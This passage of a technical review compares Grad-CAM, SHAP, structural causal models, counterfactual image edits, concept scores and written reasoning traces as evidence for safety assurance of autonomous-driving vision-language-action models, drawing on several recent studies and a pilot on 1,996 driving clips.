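The paper also compares the best causal method with the best of the other four at each stage. Hazard identification has four criteria: a directed chain of causes, the size of the effect, control for confounding, and a list of triggering conditions. The maximum is therefore 8 points. The structural causal model scores 8, and the best non-causal method, counterfactual explanation, scores 3. The gap is

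$$\Delta = \frac{8-3}{8} = 62.5\%.$$

Priyadershi and colleagues call causal methods necessary at any stage where the gap is at least 30%. Data management and incident investigation also meet this threshold, with gaps of 50% each. The gap is zero or negative at the other four stages.

They say this profile fits current practice, in which they believe SHAP, Grad-CAM and attention methods dominate development and verification. Their scores support this for verification but not for development, where neither SHAP nor Grad-CAM is admissible and written reasoning traces score best. They find Grad-CAM admissible only at verification, and SHAP only at verification and in defining safety requirements. The rubric rates what an explanation could contribute to an assurance case, which is different from the debugging use described earlier.

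### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Grad-CAM's low score rests partly on a hierarchy of causal questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, illustrate its three levels with a car that drives through a junction on a green light:

- **Association:** what tends to be present when the car proceeds?
- **Intervention:** what would change if the light turned red?
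- **Counterfactual:** the car did proceed, but would it have done so if the light had been red?

Knowing the answer at one level is generally not enough to work out the answer at a higher one. Suppose the detector finds 98% of stop signs that stand beside a white line and 90% of those that don't. It may seem to rely on the line. But suppose it actually finds 99% of large signs and 89% of small ones, whether or not there is a line, and that 90% of the signs with lines are large, compared with 10% of those without. If the two groups are the same size, half of all signs are large, and

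$$P(\text{found}\mid\text{line}) = 0.9\times0.99+0.1\times0.89 = 0.98,$$
$$P(\text{found}\mid do(\text{line})) = 0.5\times0.99+0.5\times0.89 = 0.94.$$

Here $do(\text{line})$ means painting a line beside every sign. Removing every line also gives 0.94, so the line has no effect. The counterfactual question is whether the detector would have found one particular sign that it missed if there had been a line beside it. An engineer can answer that by adding a line to the recorded frame and running the detector again.

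Priyadershi and colleagues place SHAP, Grad-CAM and written reasoning traces at the level of association. They conclude that better engineering could not enable these methods to measure the size of an effect or distinguish a root cause from a symptom.

### Causes inside the network and causes on the road

The label "association" is accurate for the paper's use of SHAP, which explained the predictions of a separate model. The researchers trained that model to use recorded features to predict how far a planned path would move. It learned which features went with large movements, so SHAP could show only those associations.

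Grad-CAM differentiates the driving network itself. Each gradient predicts how the output would change after a very small intervention on one value inside the network.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) uses gradients for this purpose in two robot models. Its method, attribution patching, runs a model on an original input and an altered one. It then estimates how the output $M$ would change if internal values $a$ from the original run replaced those in the altered run:

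$$\text{estimated effect} = (a_{\text{original}}-a_{\text{altered}})\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_{\text{altered}}}.$$

HiResCAM has nearly the same form, and its result for a cell estimates how much the score would fall if that cell's value became zero. The estimate can be wrong for such a large change, so the robot study checks its most important layers by actually replacing the values. Grad-CAM gives a rougher estimate because it averages the gradients and discards negative results, but it is still better described as a crude measure of causes inside the network than as a measure of association.

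This correction does little to raise Grad-CAM's score, because most of the criteria for hazard identification are about causes on the road. In the fog example, Grad-CAM covers only the step from image features to the stop-sign score. It can't show that fog lowered the contrast, or that the low score kept the car from braking. Its values before rescaling might count towards the criterion on effect size, but that would add at most 2 points to a hazard-identification score that is now no higher than 3. The gap would still be at least 37.5%, above the paper's threshold.

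A causal model of road conditions may show that fog makes the car miss signs without showing what the network misread in the image. It also contains only the variables that someone chose to include, so it omits white lines if nobody thought of them. A heatmap that is bright on white lines gives the engineer a reason to add them to the model.

### How much weight the scores can bear

Priyadershi and colleagues scored all the methods themselves. They plan to ask two or three outside raters to repeat the scoring blind, and they promise to downgrade any verdict the raters contest. They also show that lowering any one score by one step doesn't change any of the three verdicts, but a disagreement about principle could change many scores at once.

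The most important such principle is the meaning of "causal". Where a standard requires a chain of cause and effect, the paper interprets this as meaning Pearl's second or third level. The paper acknowledges that other readings would favour causal methods less. An engineer could also build the chain from separate pieces of evidence, such as a fog test for one link and a braking test for another. The assurance case would then contain the whole chain, even though no single explanation method produced it.

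Scoring by type of output also makes the structural causal model look stronger than it may be in practice. As the authors acknowledge, a causal diagram gets full marks for having arrows even if the arrows are wrong. They never ran Grad-CAM, so they filled in its column entirely by reasoning about its output.

The paper names attention maps among the dominant methods, but its table has no column scoring them. A raw attention map would probably fail the criterion for a directed chain, since it has no arrows either. It might do better on the criterion for a signal that is available while driving, because a transformer computes the attention weights anyway.

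### The pilot on 1,996 clips

Priyadershi and colleagues tried written reasoning traces, SHAP and a structural causal model on one vision-language-action model. They altered the camera images of 1,996 driving clips with extra brightness, darkness, noise, fog, motion blur, rain or blocked sensors. They used several strengths of each alteration and included the unaltered clips, which gave 79,840 results. They repeated the analysis on ten random splits of the clips.

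The causal model connected only brightness, darkness and noise to a change in the planned path. With a looser statistical threshold, it also connected fog, but never motion blur, rain or blocked sensors. A simple comparison of the clips before and after each alteration found effects for all seven. The paper therefore attributes the missing connections to the statistical test used to build the model, combined with sparse data for each type of alteration.

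The before-and-after comparison measures the effect of an intervention, the second level of Pearl's causal hierarchy, because the images were deliberately altered and everything else was kept the same. The paper understates this evidence by calling it correlational. An engineer doesn't need a causal diagram to learn how artificial fog affects this model. A diagram is more useful for records of real drives, where fog may come with darkness, wet roads and slower traffic.

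The pilot also included silent failures, in which the end of the planned path moved by more than a metre but the written reason stayed the same. SHAP ranked the active alteration among its top five features in 52.9% of the matched cases. That figure needs to be compared with chance, which would be 33% if there were 15 features. The model that SHAP explained accounted for only about 12% of the variation in how far paths moved, so even a perfect explanation of it would reveal little about the driving network.

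In one silent failure, brighter images changed the planned path as the car approached a stop signal. SHAP ranked brightness eighth, and the causal model's anomaly signal pointed to a symptom later in the causal chain. Across the benchmark, diagnosing the cause from such later signals was correct 30.4% of the time, no better than always guessing the most common cause (30.8%). Yet the rubric gives structural causal models the maximum score for distinguishing root causes from symptoms.

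Priyadershi and colleagues sensibly conclude from these results that a method can fail their rubric and still be useful for screening, as long as nobody presents it as the main causal evidence. For example, it can suggest possible triggers or help decide what to investigate first. The same applies to heatmaps.

### Can Grad-CAM explain a vision-language-action model?

The paper's only stated reason for not running Grad-CAM is that the method is "architecturally inapplicable" to the model under test. Other researchers have applied versions of it to related models. *SurgXBench* (2025), a study of surgical images, differentiates the score of one output word with respect to visual features in the language model's last layer. *DEX-AR* (2026) adapts Grad-CAM to models that combine images and text, using their internal token values.

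Grad-CAM can also start from an action. *DynaFLIP* (2026) applies it to robot actions by differentiating the negative squared error between the predicted and correct action, so the heatmap shows which image regions supported an accurate action. This requires knowing the correct action. The network that turns image features into actions is small, which makes the task easier than explaining a large driving model.

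Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as Grad-CAM. According to *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, some methods described as Grad-CAM for vision transformers multiply gradients directly into an attention map without computing weights for feature maps. Under a strict definition, these methods aren't Grad-CAM.

Gradient-based heatmaps also face practical obstacles in a model like Alpamayo. A gradient can't pass through the choice of a word, so a heatmap for the path would leave out any influence the image had through the written reason. The heatmap could also change with the random noise from which the model builds the path. *AnswerMap* (2026) cites research that found gradient methods very hard to apply to models with several image encoders.

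A heatmap may be misleading. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, applied Grad-CAM and raw attention to Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that describes images. They also removed objects from 307 everyday scenes and measured how much each removal changed the description. Both heatmap methods disagreed with the removal results about which objects mattered, with an average rank correlation of −0.30 for Grad-CAM and −0.34 for attention.

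An uninformative heatmap would be expected to score about zero, so the negative values suggest a systematic problem. It might lie in the heatmaps or in how the researchers combined them, since they took the highest value over every word in the description and every pixel of the object. The result is a reason for caution about using Grad-CAM in driving, but it doesn't measure how well Grad-CAM works there. The evidence suggests that Grad-CAM is difficult to apply to these models and that its faithfulness is doubtful, but it doesn't show that Grad-CAM can't be applied.

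### Counterfactual images

Yang and colleagues removed pedestrians from camera images to see whether the planned path changed. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo 1 in the same way, but with many types of object. They removed one object at a time from 210 street scenes, which gave 3,062 edited images, and measured the average distance between the paths planned before and after each removal.

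The average effects for each type of object were mostly plausible. Removing a bus moved the path by 0.66 metres, a traffic light by 0.48, a person by 0.46 and a car by 0.35. Red lights had a larger effect (0.76 metres) than green ones (0.23).

Results for individual objects were much less reliable. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different random seeds, only about 40% of the objects ranked in the top three stayed there. In one scene, a tennis racket ranked as the most influential object. The test conditions may have contributed, because the model received a single still image from the front camera and blank images from the other cameras. An engineer should also rerun the model several times on the unedited image to learn how much the path varies between runs.

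Panda and colleagues also point out that removing one object may change little when several give the car a reason to stop, such as a person on a crossing and two red lights. If removing either light moves the path by 0.1 metres but removing both moves it by 2 metres, testing objects one at a time would miss the lights' importance. A scene with 15 objects has 105 pairs and 455 groups of three, and a heatmap can help an engineer choose which groups to test.

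Heatmaps can also highlight things that object removal misses. The researchers removed only what an object detector had found, so they never removed shadows, puddles or patches of worn paint.

Attention maps may miss some influences that object removal finds. Panda and colleagues examined the token that connects Alpamayo's language component to its path-planning component. In about 17% of object removals, this token changed less than the median amount, but the accuracy of the path changed more than the median. An attention map for that token alone might therefore overlook the removed object. If the two changes were unrelated, 25% of removals would have fallen into this group, so the token carries some of the influence but not all of it.

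### Concept-based explanations

Concept scores, which helped some people reject a faulty model in Adebayo and colleagues' user study, can test whether a detector relies on a sign's colour, shape or lettering. For colour, the engineer collects images with and without red surfaces and records the network's internal values for each. A simple classifier then finds the direction $v$ that best separates the two groups. The concept score for a particular sign is the gradient of its stop-sign score along that direction:

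$$s = \nabla_a y\cdot v.$$

With only two internal values, a gradient of (2, −1) and a "redness" direction of (0.6, 0.8) have a dot product of 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so slightly more redness would raise the score. The engineer can repeat this for octagons and lettering, and compare the results with those for directions computed from random groups of images.

A heatmap can help the engineer choose which properties to test. For example, the engineer might test poles if the heatmap highlights the pole, or colour and shape if it highlights the sign.

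The direction $v$ may also represent something other than the intended concept. If most red surfaces in the collected images are signs, $v$ may represent signs instead of redness. The engineer should include images of red cars and advertisements, and confirm the result by recolouring real signs.

Large driving models may not store concepts in a form that people can easily name. Panda and colleagues tried to translate Alpamayo's internal values into words from its vocabulary. Removing an object from the image changed the probability of its name by only about 0.00001, and "bus" became slightly more likely after they removed the bus. They conclude that the image tokens represent the scene's geometry and relations, not the names of objects. A direction learned from example images could still work where this translation failed, but the engineer would first have to show that it separates new images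 correctly.

### Written reasons

A written reason can express what a heatmap can't, such as "slow down because the car ahead is braking". A change in the reason can also be a useful warning signal. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) added noise, fog, darkness or brightness to 1,996 driving scenarios and compared Alpamayo R1's written reasons and planned paths before and after. When the reason changed by even one word, the path deviated by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when the reason stayed the same.

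The path probably deviates less at each point than those distances suggest, because the formula appears to combine the deviations at all 64 points into one number. If so, 21.8 metres corresponds to a typical deviation of about 2.7 metres per point, and 4.1 metres to about half a metre.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj then treated every changed reason as an alarm and every deviation above 5 metres, on the same measure, as unsafe:

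| Condition | Unsafe deviations caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 79% | 4% |
| Light fog | 77% | 4% |
| Heavy fog | 60% | 10% |
| Severe noise | 63% | 27% |
| All eight conditions | 65% | 10% |

The alarm therefore missed about a third of the unsafe deviations, and it worked worst under severe noise, when the paths deviated most often. It also needs the reason the model would have written for a clean image, which a car in fog doesn't have. The paper suggests comparing the reasons for successive frames instead, but this has not yet been tested.

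They describe the link between reasons and paths as correlational, because both may depend on the same internal information without one controlling the other. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this by editing the written reason and leaving the images unchanged. For example, they changed "nudge left" to "nudge right" and measured how much further the path moved than it did after a harmless rewording. For scale, they compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras.

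In Alpamayo 1.5, the most effective edit had 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. In Alpamayo R1, one kind of edit reached 15%, but the other two changes of meaning stayed below about 3%. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler affected two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, more than changing its meaning did. This fits the *Lost in Fog* results, because a changed reason can be a sign that the path has changed too, even if the reason has little influence on the path.

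The stated direction was also a poor guide to the actual one in the Alpamayo models. In 155 cases, Alpamayo 1.5 generated text describing an upcoming move to the left or right, and its path ended on that side in 71 of them, about as often as expected by chance. AutoVLA's path matched the stated direction in 187 of 202 cases on one dataset. Bends in the road may explain some of the mismatches, because a car that moves slightly left on a right-hand bend can still end up further to the right.

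The results were more encouraging when Manalu and colleagues erased an object from the image that a model had named in its reason, because the new reason no longer mentioned it. However, the new path did not always match the new reason, and an engineer who checked only the text would conclude that the model had responded correctly.

A model that answers questions about causes well may still plan poorly. Chembu and colleagues tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about what was influencing a car. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Across models, accuracy on these questions was unrelated to the accuracy of the planned paths, although 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

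Heatmaps and written reasons can also both miss an input that is in neither the image nor the text. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained driving models with and without camera images, written reasoning, and information about the car's speed, past movement and route. Planning changed little without the written reasoning but became much worse without the information about the car and its route. A model trained with that information alone, without any images, planned as well as or better than one trained with everything.

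Song and colleagues measured attention across all the inputs and found that planning attended mainly to the information about the car and its route. The training comparison supports that reading. An attention map drawn only over the camera image could still be bright on a pedestrian in such a model. Song and colleagues also propose a test that needs no retraining, in which engineers change the recorded speed or past positions slightly, leave the images alone, and see how much the planning score falls. If a small error in the recorded speed makes the planned path much worse, the planner depends on that speed in a way that no heatmap over the camera image could show.
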